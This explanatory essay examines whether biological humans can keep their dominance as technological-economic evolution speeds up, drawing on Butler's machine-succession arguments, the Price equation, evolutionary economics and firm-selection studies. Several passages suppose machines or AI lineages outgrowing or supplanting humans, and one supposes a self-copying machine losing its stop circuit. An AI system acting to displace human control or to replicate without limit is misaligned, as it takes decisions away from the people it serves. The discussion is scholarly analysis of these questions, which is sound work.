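# Biological evolution and technological-economic evolution: can human dominance survive both?

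## What it means to say two kinds of evolution compete

Biological evolution is change in populations of organisms across generations. Technological-economic evolution is change in machines, techniques and firms as variants arise, are copied, and do better or worse in markets and war. Since 1863 writers have argued that the technological process resembles the biological one closely enough to become its rival, and that humans, who are products of biology, could lose their dominance to the things they make.

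Human dominance means that biological humans control most resources and the decisions that shape the future. This is different from being numerous or having a large total mass. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimate that all living matter contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon and that humans account for about 0.06 billion, or roughly 0.01%. That is close to the figure for termites or Antarctic krill, and less than the 0.1 billion tonnes for livestock. Cattle and pigs have left an extraordinary number of descendants but decide almost nothing. Humans could in principle end up in a similar position, numerous and well fed but no longer dominant.

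Vitousek, Mooney and colleagues measured human dominance by resource use in *Human Domination of Earth's Ecosystems* (1997). People had transformed between a third and a half of the land surface, used more than half of the accessible fresh water, and fixed more atmospheric nitrogen than all natural sources on land combined. Control over decisions has no comparable measure, and people could in principle lose it while the resource figures stayed high.

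### The conditions for natural selection

Natural selection is change in a population because some heritable variants leave more copies or descendants than others. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals vary, the variants differ in fitness, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Fitness here means the expected number of copies or descendants a variant leaves, regardless of its value to anyone.

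None of these conditions requires genes. Lewontin noted that a population would evolve just as well if the resemblance between parents and offspring came from cultural inheritance, and he applied the conditions to things much simpler than organisms. Spiegelman and his colleagues had put a single molecule of RNA into a solution of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme, and under some conditions faulty copies that replicated faster took over the mixture. Because the conditions are so general, it is reasonable to ask whether firms or machines evolve in the same sense as finches, but someone still has to show that they meet the conditions.

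The conditions also have exceptions. Lewontin called them both necessary and sufficient in a 1985 passage reproduced in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects counterexamples to both claims. One comes from Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. In his example, two variants leave the same average number of offspring, but one spreads because it reproduces twice as fast. Counting offspring per generation misses this difference, which matters here because much of the worry about technology is about speed.

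Lewontin's conditions can also hold without any evolution following. Suppose profitable firms attract more imitators than unprofitable ones, and imitators generally resemble the firms they copy. The industry may still not move towards the profitable practice if the firms with the most imitators are the ones whose imitators copy badly. The philosopher Samir Okasha therefore replaces two of the conditions with one, which is that parents who leave more offspring must also have offspring with more of the trait.

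### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any change in the average of a trait into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else:

mean fitness × change in mean trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the value of the trait in one member of the population, w is the number of offspring or copies it leaves, and Δz is the average trait value of those copies minus its own. Cov(w, z), the selection term, is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative when they leave fewer. E(w Δz), the transmission term, is the average change in the trait from original to copy, with each original weighted by the number of copies it leaves.

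Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, gives the example of a grocer with three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, an average of 0.5. A shopper handles all three, which lowers each one's quality by 0.05, and buys the best. Her apple has a quality of 0.85, which is 0.35 above the original average. Selection contributed +0.4 and handling −0.05. Mann measures fitness as the ratio of a type's later share of the population to its earlier share, so the apples have fitnesses of 3, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1. The same measure works for a firm's share of a market or a machine's share of energy use.

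The shopper chooses deliberately, but her choice still falls under the selection term. So people's choice of which technologies survive does not show that technology lies outside selection, though it matters a great deal for who controls the outcome. Technology looks least like biology in the transmission term. Genes mostly pass to offspring unaltered, but an engineer who copies a rival's pump will usually try to improve it. Such improvements enter through E(w Δz) and require no competition between pumps.

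Researchers disagree about how much the Price equation can prove. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, defends it as an identity that rewrites total change to give selection its own term. He grants that its abstract form contains too little information to follow a population through several rounds of selection. Nowak and Highfield, two critics he quotes, call it the equivalent of a tautology and say it can fool people into thinking they have built a model. The critics are right about one common misuse. If automated firms grow faster than others this year, the covariance is positive, but that doesn't tell us whether automation caused the growth or what will happen next year. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* argues more generally that the terms have a causal meaning only once someone adds assumptions about what causes what.

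### Three meanings of "incompatible", and a denial

Someone who calls biological and technological-economic evolution incompatible may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support another. A fourth claim is that the two are not incompatible, because they were never separate processes.

In the plainest sense, the two processes compete for the same resources, so that land, energy or materials that go to machines and firms are lost to people. Mammals offer a precedent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, and wild mammals less than half of what they did. One group can lose even while the total grows. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the mass of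 all mammals has grown about fourfold since before the great extinctions of large animals, while that of wild mammals fell about sixfold. But faster growth on one side does not prove a contest over resources. Lewontin pointed out that selection occurs between two strains of bacteria even when they have more broth than either can use, as long as one divides sooner. Evidence of a contest would be a fall in what humans themselves hold or can afford that someone can trace to the expansion of machines or firms.

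Incompatibility may instead mean that traits that bring success in the economy lower the number of children people have, or the reverse. The same trait z would then covary positively with one kind of fitness and negatively with the other. To test this, a researcher has to measure both kinds of fitness in the same population. The researcher also has to measure transmission, because a habit that leaves people with fewer children can persist for as long as each generation learns it afresh. Opposed selection also doesn't always produce a winner. Lewontin describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle outgrows the normal one inside mixed cells, but cells with only the abnormal particle die, so the mixture persists.

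A faster evolutionary process could make a slower one irrelevant even if the two did not conflict over resources or traits. Cultural transmission, which is inheritance by learning from and imitating anyone, not only parents, can spread a technique within a single lifetime. Comparing speeds fairly is difficult because both cultural and biological rates of change look higher over short intervals than over long ones. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* accounted for this and still found cultural change significantly faster. Waring and Wood (2021) reviewed the literature in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* and concluded that culture appears to have greater adaptive potential than genetic inheritance. In their view, culture increasingly bypasses genetic evolution and weakens the capacity of genes to adapt.

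Speed still matters. But other researchers hold that genes constrain culture. If so, genetic evolution, though slower, sets limits that cultural evolution cannot cross. Settling the question would require measuring how much of the difference in people's survival and reproduction comes from culture and how much from genes. Nautilus reports that Waring and Wood regard their theory as testable and propose to measure the shift in both physical traits and fitness. Even if they are right about genes, human dominance might not suffer. Their examples of culture at work include hospitals and public health systems, which keep biological humans alive.

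All three claims conflict with the view that one process is part of the other. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, counts tools, language and cultural practices among the things that the human lineage has produced from within itself. A lineage is a line of organisms, firms or AI systems linked by copying or descent. These products change how humans survive and reproduce, but they depend on human populations to sustain them. On this view, asking whether humans can survive technology makes little more sense than asking whether birds can survive nests. Van den Bergh, in *Human Evolution beyond Biology and Culture*, supports this view by noting that genes and culture have influenced each other since human groups first had a culture. He also describes biology, the economy and technology by a single scheme of variety, selection, innovation and replication. The shared scheme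 gives the view only limited support, because two species that both follow it can still be rivals.

Rainey notes that in dogs, Tasmanian devils and marine bivalves, tumour cells have escaped the bodies that produced them and now pass from animal to animal as independent lineages that harm their hosts. A technology's origin in the human lineage therefore does not guarantee how it will behave later. The relevant evidence is whether machines still need humans to multiply, and whether the human and machine lineages flourish or fail together. For a composite of humans and AI to count as one evolving individual, Rainey also requires that reproduction and heredity operate on the composite.

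### How fast a small advantage adds up

A line of firms or machines that holds 1% of resources will catch up with a rival that holds the other 99% in about 94 years if it grows 5% a year faster. The ratio between them starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.05 each year, so it reaches 1 after ln 99 / ln 1.05 years.

A gene variant that starts at 1% of a population and has a 1% advantage in each generation reaches 50% after ln 99 / ln 1.01 generations, or about 462. With 28-year generations, that takes about 13,000 years. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* uses a 20-year generation, which would shorten the time to about 9,200 years.

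The economic line is faster by a factor of about 137. A factor of 28 comes from the length of a human generation, and the remaining factor of about 5 from the larger advantage. Biological evolution can also be fast. In the RNA experiments that Lewontin describes, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in the presence of an inhibitor, and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, a mutant that began at 1% would equal the original in number in about 26 minutes. The speed depends on the size of the advantage and the time between rounds of copying, which is why the number of AI generations that fit into one human generation matters to later models.

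The faster economic line gains share slowly at first. After 47 years, half the time to parity, it still holds only 9% of resources, but over the next 94 years its share rises to 91%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same pattern in genetics, where the covariance in the Price equation is low while a variant is rare and highest at intermediate frequencies, even though the fitnesses never change. Someone who judged the danger by visible change would see little danger for decades.

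Parity compares the two lines' shares of the total, and a line's share can shrink while the line itself grows. If the slower line grows by 2% a year, it will be more than six times its starting size when the faster one catches up. Its owners may be richer than ever when they are about to lose their majority. Whether they can keep getting richer depends on whether the two lines draw on the same limited resources.

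All these figures rest on assumptions that real cases seldom meet. They assume that the advantage is steady. If the 5% advantage lasts only 20 years, the faster line's share stops rising at about 2.6%. If the advantage belongs to whichever type is rarer, as it does for some genes, the population settles at a stable mixture and neither type takes over. The figures also assume faithful copying. If one copy in a hundred reverts to the rival type, a 1% advantage vanishes, since 1.01 × 0.99 is slightly less than 1. Finally, the figures leave out chance, which can eliminate a rare variant however large its advantage.

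They also assume that the losing side does nothing. But people, unlike genes, can notice their own decline. Those who start with 99% of resources have decades to copy the newcomer's methods, buy it, tax it or ban it, if they see a reason to and can agree among themselves.

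## 1863 to 1945: machines as rivals or as human limbs

People who foresee their own decline could try to destroy whatever is overtaking them, and in 1863 Samuel Butler called for people to destroy machines for this reason. Butler was an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who had read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. His two views of machines still have defenders. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Press newspaper in Christchurch, he argued that humans were breeding their own successors. Two years later, he argued in the same newspaper that machines were extra limbs of the human body.

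### Machines as successors

Butler began by comparing a simple lever with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the time. He wrote that machines had advanced from one to the other faster than any animal or plant had evolved. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, with species, extinctions and vestigial organs. In his account, the pocket watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and if people one day used only watches, clocks would become extinct, as some reptiles had.

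Butler wrote that "subservience to the use of man" plays the role among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. People keep and improve the machines that serve them and stop making the others. Butler's letter partly explains how machines bred for service could end up in charge. People want machines that are powerful and need less watching, so makers keep adding to what Butler considered the machine's counterpart of intellect. Meanwhile, more and more people spend their lives tending machines. Butler expected that humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

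He closed by demanding the destruction of every machine, and added that if readers thought this impossible, that proved they were already slaves. That conclusion doesn't follow, because people can be unable to give something up without being controlled by it, as with wheat.

### Machines as limbs

Butler answered his own argument in *Lucubratio Ebria* (1865), where he called it a mistake to treat machines as creatures that would triumph over humanity. He now saw a machine as a limb that its owner keeps outside the body, and described a human being as a "vertebrate machinate mammal".

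Butler's history of these limbs starts with an ape that carried a stick. Over millions of years, carrying sticks accustomed its descendants to standing upright. They found that the stick also worked as a club and a lever, and their minds grew as they handled more things. Bees have no hands and add nothing to their bodies, so their way of life changes no faster than their bodies do. Butler had no evidence for the stick, and he seems to have assumed that a habit acquired in life becomes hereditary, which biologists now reject as a general mechanism. But natural selection could produce the same result if apes that stood upright made better use of sticks and left more offspring.

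Butler concluded, half joking, that if tools are limbs, then people who own more of them are more highly organised animals. He proposed to rate the rich by the horsepower they could set in motion, and he thought rich and poor differed far more in physical organisation than the races did. He added that a thousand-horse man was not a better man than a one-horse man. The idea matters for human dominance because control could pass to the few people who own most of the machines, even if machines never rule anyone.

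### The Book of the Machines

Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) is a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed most of its machines. Butler recalled in a later preface that the 1863 letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. The narrator translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that set off the destruction, and summarises a reply by a writer who sees machines as human limbs. Neither fictional writer can safely be assumed to speak for Butler, but the treatise contains better arguments than the letter.

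The treatise warns about how fast machines are changing, not about any existing machine, and explains how servants could become masters. Animals improve because they struggle with one another. Machines can't struggle, so people do it for them, and anyone who fails to adopt the better machine falls behind those who do. Humans still do the selecting, as they did in 1863, but competition limits what they can select. A mill owner who dislikes a new loom can refuse it only if his rivals refuse it too. The treatise makes a similar point about a train driver, who is able to stop the engine at any time but chooses to stop only where his employers have arranged, because they provide his food and warmth.

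The writer who sees machines as human limbs worries instead that they might equalize people's powers and reduce competition so much that physically weak people would survive and pass on their weakness. Eventually the whole body might become vestigial. The Erewhonians side with his opponent and destroy every invention of the previous 271 years.

### What the clover shows

The treatise also answers the objection that machines can never be a form of life because they have no reproductive system. Its writer replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and humans could be part of the machines' system in the same way.

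The writer answers a possible objection that machines do not reproduce their own kind; a thimble, for example, is made by machinery but makes nothing itself. He points out that a butterfly's egg becomes a caterpillar first, and that most ants and bees never breed. He says a steam engine resembles a city more than a single animal, since each part has its own specialised breeders and another department assembles the parts.

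The clover example is a good answer to the objection as stated, because Lewontin's conditions for selection do not require a parent to copy itself. Spiegelman's RNA molecules evolved even though the experimenters supplied the copying enzyme.

But a bee carries pollen containing the clover's own hereditary material, and it does not redesign the next clover plant. Engineers pass on a steam engine's design through drawings, tools and their own knowledge, and they revise it on the way. Much of the change in machines therefore belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation. The butterfly comparison omits a related difference, which is that a butterfly's egg develops through caterpillar and chrysalis into another butterfly that lays eggs, whereas a thimble takes no part in making the next thimble.

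If each part of a machine has its own breeders, it is also hard to know what to count as reproduction. A valve design can multiply while the engines that contained it go out of production. Anyone who claims that machines are out-reproducing humans has to specify whether they are counting copies of parts or of whole machines.

Reproducing through another species also doesn't determine which species dominates. Bees and flowers need each other, and many flowers have evolved to suit bees. Clover that depended entirely on bumblebees would die out with them. Comparing machines to clover helps Butler show that machines could evolve, but it counts against the idea that they could outlast the humans who copy them.

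### Whether dependence makes machines kind

Butler found this dependence reassuring in 1863. He wrote that humans treat their livestock well because they need it, and that machines would treat humans kindly for the same reason, since they would need humans to deliver their young, feed them, repair them and dispose of their dead. Unlike humans, machines would not eat their livestock. He expected people to be better off as domesticated animals than they were in the wild.

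The writer of the treatise in *Erewhon* gives the same argument but attributes it to people he despises. He never refutes it, and says only that he cannot bear to think of his race being surpassed, just as he could not bear to think that his ancestors were anything but human. The two sides could therefore agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether comfort without dominance is acceptable.

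The argument is weak as a prediction. Butler believed that meat-eating had on balance made livestock happier, but few people who have seen a modern poultry shed would agree. Livestock have no say in how long they live. An owner who needs animals has a reason to maintain the supply, but this may do little for any one animal. Dependence also doesn't explain why a machine that used resources on human welfare would leave more copies than one that left this to other machines. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) tested Butler's claim in a formal model and found that dependence favours helpful AI only if humans direct their support to the systems that help them.

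Butler also admitted that machines might stop depending on humans to reproduce. He wrote that humans have an interest in machines that can make machines, so machines may eventually gain the reproductive organs they lack. If he was right, people are working to end the dependence that was supposed to protect them.

### From the body to the mind, and then outside both

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, argued in *The Origin of Human Races and the Antiquity of Man* (1864) that tools and intelligence shield the human body from selection. When winters grow colder, the animals with the thickest fur survive, but humans make warmer clothes. A predator that runs short of sheep and has to attack buffalo needs stronger claws and teeth, whereas human hunters can sharpen their spears, dig a pitfall or hunt together. Humans also feed their sick, so an injury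 that would kill a solitary animal does not always kill a person.

The body therefore stops changing, and selection acts on the mental and moral qualities that make these responses possible, such as foresight, self-restraint and the capacity to act together. In this account, tools change which human traits selection acts on, rather than competing with human biology.

Butler thought that tools such as the stick reshaped the body, while Wallace thought that tools such as the spear spared it from having to change. Later evidence suggests that both happen, since a technology can protect the body from one selection pressure and expose it to another. Wallace thought that keeping animals for food made any great change in human digestion unnecessary, but gene variants that let adults digest milk have become common in several populations with a long history of dairying.

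Wallace also used his argument to rank peoples. He claimed that Europeans were mentally and morally superior, and that the extinction of the peoples they colonised was therefore inevitable. He offered no measurement of anyone's mind, and he treated conquest, dispossession and imported disease as part of an "unequal mental and physical struggle", although a people may lose its land to an army merely because its weapons are inferior. The argument about shielding does not depend on his ranking.

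Six years later Wallace still held that the body had largely escaped selection, but he no longer believed that selection could explain the mind. In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), he argued that selection would have given "savage man" a brain only slightly better than an ape's, but his brain was nearly as good as a philosopher's. That is hard to reconcile with Wallace's earlier ranking of peoples by intellect. It also means that the difference between a society with javelins and one with railways must lie mostly outside the brain.

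In 1945 Alfred Lotka, a mathematician who studied population dynamics, named this kind of adaptation exosomatic evolution, meaning evolution outside the body, as distinct from endosomatic evolution within it. A telescope extends the eye and a vehicle extends the legs. Selection can improve eyes and legs only slowly, through differences in survival over many generations, but people can improve a telescope within a few years. Lotka thus placed most adaptation outside the organism, whereas Wallace had described it as shifting from the body to the mind. On Lotka's account, one can ask how much of what keeps people alive is outside their bodies, and who controls it, without assuming that humans and machines are rivals.

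Lotka's methods were less suited to studying control. According to *Darwin and Lotka*, he modelled evolution by analogy with thermodynamics, treated populations as closed and usually large units, and inferred the underlying processes from totals. Totals can hide conflicts, however, because the energy that humans and their machines use together could rise while the amount that serves human needs falls, much as the total mass of mammals grew while that of wild mammals shrank.

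### Whether a limb can harm the body

In *Evolution as Physics*, Bejan (2016) defends a modern version of the view that machines are human limbs. He calls humans and technology "one species, not two", and compares a heat exchanger to an animal's toenails. He points out that aircraft and animals follow similar scaling rules: speed rises with roughly the one-sixth power of body mass, and engine or muscle mass rises in proportion to total mass. These regularities are good evidence that flying things face the same physical constraints, but poor evidence that humans and aircraft are one species, since birds and aircraft share them too. Rainey's more demanding test for a merged individual requires reproduction and heredity to operate on the composite. Humans with aircraft fail it because children are born without aircraft, and factories go on building aircraft whether or not the pilots have children.

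This separation allows a mechanical limb to have interests of its own. In the evolutionary sense, a product's interest is whatever increases the number of copies, so a product can have one without having a mind. The cells of an arm share the body's genes, which reach the next generation only through eggs and sperm. Apart from rare cases such as contagious tumours, an arm's cells therefore gain nothing lasting by harming the body. But a manufacturer can copy a product regardless of how its users fare. Cigarettes, for example, sell well because they are hard to give up, even though they kill many of the people who smoke them.

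A mechanical limb may belong to someone other than the people it affects. Butler described the railway train as a foot that five hundred people may own at once, but the passengers do not decide where it goes. A power loom is a limb of the mill owner and a competitor of the hand weaver, so it serves some humans and not others.

Weapons are a difficult case for the view that machines are human limbs, because they can harm people even when every weapon obeys its owner. In *Erewhon*, the enemies of machinery fight a civil war to abolish machines using every military improvement they know of, and weapons old and new multiply. Each side may be worse off than if neither were armed, but neither can safely disarm first.

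## From 1950: whether markets select firms and technologies

The argument in *Erewhon* implies that a mill owner who dislikes a new loom has to adopt it once his rivals do. The American economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that the loom could replace older ones across the industry even if no mill owner noticed its advantage. If he was right, people could lose control of economic change without anyone deciding to give it up.

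### Survival without foresight

Alchian argued that under uncertainty a firm often has no single most profitable action to choose, although economists at the time generally assumed that firms chose one. Each option has a range of possible results, the ranges overlap, and the option with the higher average profit may also carry a higher risk of ruin. He therefore focused on which firms survive rather than how they choose. Profitable firms continue and loss-making firms disappear, whatever their owners' reasoning. Just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs, a firm only has to be better than its actual competitors to survive.

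In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an observer might call them wise. If the petrol supply moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers can start again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed course.

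The same reasoning applies to labour. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman reports in a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive. The industry can therefore shift from workers to machines even if no firm replaces anyone.

Alchian thought that real businesses copy what successful firms have in common, such as their price mark-ups and accounting ratios, rather than act at random. Sometimes they copy badly and find something better by accident. He called imitation, innovation and positive profits the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

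He also warned that a firm's survival may be due to luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is back to even. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years their heirs would still be playing about a dozen of the games. Nobody can therefore tell whether a company that has lasted a century was just lucky without knowing how many companies started out alongside it.

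The Chicago example works only because each traveller keeps to one road. If travellers picked a new road every morning, those who found petrol on Monday would be no more likely than anyone else to find it on Tuesday. The economist Sidney Winter similarly objected that Alchian had not explained how a firm keeps the behaviour that made it profitable, or how others can learn behaviour that succeeded by accident. Winter added that selection will be weak where competition is weak.

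According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists credit Alchian with reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value his article as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profit. His argument cannot fully support that defence. Alchian compared a firm that proceeds by trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of one rock, but it may never reach the top of the mound, because it would have to go down first.

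### Penrose and the businessman's intentions

Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, attacked Alchian's analogy in 1952. As Levallois recounts in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she held that one process can help explain another only if the two have enough in common. Businessmen act on purpose, usually in search of profit, and in her view a biological analogy could not account for that. She argued that calling innovations chance mutations left them unexplained, and that treating a firm's growth as the unfolding of its genetic nature was obscurantism, because she saw nothing in a firm that worked as genes do.

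Penrose also objected on political grounds. She wrote that such analogies surround the growth of firms with an "aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability" and divert attention from human decisions and public policy. She quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had compared the growth of a large business to the breeding of a perfect rose, for which the gardener sacrifices the early buds around it. Levallois argues that Penrose's distrust of conservatism contributed to her rejection of the analogy. It may have, but her warning was sound, because Rockefeller's oil company beat some of its competitors with the help of secret railway rebates, which legislators later banned.

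Selection can occur even when businessmen act intentionally, just as it does when a shopper picks the best apple. Penrose's objection is stronger against the idea that variation is blind. If managers can foresee what will work, they will make most of the improvements themselves, leaving little for the market to select. So the dispute depends on how well firms foresee results and how reliably they keep and copy what works. Later in life, Penrose became less hostile to evolutionary thinking in economics and praised its growth.

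### Routines in place of genes

Winter himself supplied the missing mechanism, with Richard Nelson, in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They proposed that firms inherit routines, which are regular ways of doing things, from running a machine to deciding how much to spend on research. Much of the knowledge in a routine is tacit, meaning that the people who use it cannot fully describe it, and the organisation retains it through practice. Routines also persist because changing them could reopen settled conflicts over who does what. As a first approximation, a firm will do next year what it did last year, so it has the persistence that Alchian gave his travellers.

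A firm with a profitable routine can copy it by building a second plant. It moves a few experienced workers there, trains others beside the people who already do the job, and checks the original whenever the copy goes wrong. Copying can still fail. Nelson and Winter cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who watched a machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary fail for a year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked in Germany. A rival has a harder task because it cannot inspect the original plant. It may take the product apart or hire away key employees, but it has to work out the rest itself. A growing firm therefore copies its own routines more accurately than other firms can.

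Some variation comes from accidents, as when an employee leaves and nobody else knows how to do the job in the same way. Variation also comes from search, the deliberate effort to find a better routine, which often follows losses. Search may itself be routine, as when a firm spends 4% of its sales on research every year but can't predict what the research will find. This account is a good reply to Penrose because it includes people's intentions without assuming that they succeed. Nobody in a complex organisation understands all of it, so a change that looks like an obvious improvement to one person can do damage elsewhere.

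Selection then depends on profit. Profitable firms can expand and carry their routines into new plants, while a firm that loses money may shrink because it cannot replace a worn-out machine. But a failing firm may also survive by finding a new routine, and a count of bankruptcies would miss the loss of the old one. In their formal models, Nelson and Winter assumed that an expanding firm copies its routine perfectly, although they doubted that even close copying was possible in practice.

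### Knowledge and techniques

The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks that useful knowledge evolves, and he treats firms and households mainly as its users. In *Science, Technology, and Knowledge* (2016), his unit is the technique, a set of instructions for harnessing nature in production. Techniques draw on a larger body of knowledge about how nature works. An earlier paper, *Innovation and Selection in Evolutionary Models of Technology* (1997), compares this body of knowledge to an organism's genes and the technique to the organism that develops from them. The knowledge limits which techniques are possible but does not determine which ones people use. A technique can also rest on very little of this knowledge. When Europeans adopted cinchona bark, which contains quinine, against malaria in the late seventeenth century, they knew only that it worked.

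Mokyr accepts that the comparison with biological evolution fails in some respects. Experience with a technique can add to the knowledge behind it, whereas in standard genetics nothing an animal learns alters the genes it passes on. Lost techniques can also sometimes be recovered, unlike extinct species. The Chinese lost the ability to build the great clock that Su Sung made in 1086, but Joseph Needham and his associates reconstructed it in the twentieth century from pictures and some assumptions about the missing parts.

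People always know more techniques than they can use, so they have to choose, and Mokyr stresses that they do so consciously. Their criteria also vary. Nineteenth-century Americans put price and efficiency first, while the French often preferred goods made individually to order. Some countries chose nuclear power and others stayed with fossil fuels. Conscious choice leaves more room for human control than Alchian's travellers have. But Mokyr calls the selection myopic, because a choice that is reasonable on present knowledge can start a path that leads to worse results. People may therefore control each choice of technique and still have little control over the combined result of a century of choices.

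### Yudkowsky's objection

Even if firms and techniques meet the basic conditions for selection, the selection may be too weak to produce complex adaptations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, argued this in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He accepted that corporations compete for limited resources, sometimes go out of business and occasionally spin off new ones. But complex adaptations need cumulative selection, in which each improvement spreads and lasts long enough for the next to build on it. This requires copies to resemble their originals over many generations, variants to differ substantially in how much they reproduce, and new individuals to keep replacing a large part of the population.

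Corporations copy themselves inaccurately. Much of a company's character comes from its senior officers, and a chief executive cannot be duplicated when the company splits. If each spin-off keeps 80% of whatever made its parent different from the average firm, 41% of the original difference is left after four generations and only 11% after ten. By contrast, DNA copying introduces about one error per hundred million bases in each generation.

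Corporations have also had little time to evolve. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and he estimates that corporations have had ten generations at most. If a corporate generation lasted ten years, 768 generations would take 7,680 years, even with perfect copying.

His third argument is that market selection supplies little information. A market that eliminates seven firms out of eight supplies three bits, as much as the answers to three yes-or-no questions. A complex feature of a company may take hundreds of bits to specify, and Yudkowsky concludes that human intelligence supplies nearly all of them. He compares bankruptcy to the explosion of short-lived stars. These explosions make long-lived stars a larger share of those we see, but they do not make new stars last longer, because new stars do not copy old ones.

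Evolution requires variation as well as accurate copying. Yudkowsky imagines tiny self-copying machines whose instructions are encrypted, so that any error scrambles the instructions completely. The machines could multiply enormously and still hardly evolve, because they would all be alike. In the Price equation, the covariance between a trait and reproduction is tiny when the trait barely varies.

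### Franchises, software and imitation

A restaurant franchise avoids the problem of poor copying. Each new outlet follows a manual from head office instead of learning from an earlier outlet, so errors do not build up. But the manual suppresses variation, much as encryption does in Yudkowsky's machines. When one outlet finds a better way to cook, the method usually spreads because head office tests it and rewrites the manual. Rival chains give selection more variation to act on, but there are few of them.

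Software comes much closer to Yudkowsky's conditions. A computer can copy a program millions of times without error, and a popular program may leave millions of times more copies than an unpopular one. Programmers can also copy a project, change it and release their own version, which others then copy, forming lineages that keep changes over many generations. But programmers still make most of the changes, so accurate copying preserves and spreads human design more than it replaces it.

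Imitation is the most serious difficulty for Yudkowsky's count of generations. A commenter on his post pointed out that corporations can copy a successful idea without anything like biological reproduction. A way of managing stock might pass through ten companies in twenty years while all ten survive. On Nelson and Winter's account, each transfer counts as a generation of the routine, so ten generations of corporations may contain many more generations of routines. The copies are often poor, but an imitator can judge its copy by the results and correct it, which a gene cannot do. This defends the claim that business practices accumulate improvements, but it does not show that the market produced them, because people judged and corrected the copies.

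Another commenter observed that selection can matter without building anything complex. If one self-copying machine lost the circuit that makes it stop copying, a single round of selection would be enough for a disaster. Yudkowsky's argument is about the limits of what selection can design, but a simple and dangerous trait that already exists can spread without further design.

### How strongly markets select

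Economists measure selection among firms by splitting productivity growth into parts. Average productivity is the sum of each firm's productivity p multiplied by its share s of the industry's labour. If no firm enters or leaves, and P is the average at the start, the change in the average is

ΔP = Σ s Δp + Σ (p − P) Δs + Σ Δp Δs

The term Σ s Δp measures improvement within firms, and Σ (p − P) Δs measures reallocation, which is positive when labour moves to firms that were already better than average. The remaining term is positive when the firms that improve also grow.

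Suppose two firms each employ half of an industry's workers. One makes 10 units per worker each hour and the other makes 6, so the average is 8. A year later the better firm makes 11 units and employs 60% of the workers, while the other still makes 6, so the average is 9. Improvement within firms contributed 0.5 of the increase, reallocation 0.4 and the combined term 0.1. Some economists instead use average shares and productivities over the period, which removes the combined term and gives 0.55 for improvement and 0.45 for reallocation. The results of such studies depend partly on the formula used.

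Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth*, studied manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Improvement within firms contributed more to productivity growth than reallocation between them did. A firm's growth was also more closely related to recent changes in its own productivity than to how productive it was relative to its rivals. Yu, Dosi and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern among Chinese manufacturers in *Inside the Virtuous Circle between Productivity, Profitability, Investment and Corporate Growth*. Changes in productivity explained 15% to 20% of the variation in firms' growth rates, while profitability directly explained less than 5%. But profitable firms were more likely to make large investments, and firms that invested grew faster.

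These results suggest that profit and expansion are linked, as in Nelson and Winter's theory, but only loosely. Competition may still be important, because improvements a firm makes out of fear of bankruptcy or by copying a rival count as internal. Reallocation also does not prove that markets select for efficiency, since a firm may gain workers because a competitor's factory burned down.

Most studies also measure productivity by revenue, which mixes efficiency with price. For example, suppose two bakeries use the same inputs, but one makes 120 loaves and sells them at $1.00 each, while the other makes 100 and sells them at $1.30. The second looks more productive because it takes in $130 rather than $120, even though it makes less bread.

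Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated the effects of efficiency and demand on plant survival. They used American census records that gave both physical quantities and revenue for plants making eleven fairly uniform products, including bread, concrete and ice. Physically more productive plants tended to charge less, while those with high revenue productivity tended to charge more. Efficiency and strong demand each helped plants to survive, and earlier studies that relied on revenue had understated both effects. Those studies had also underestimated the efficiency of new plants, which charged less than established ones.

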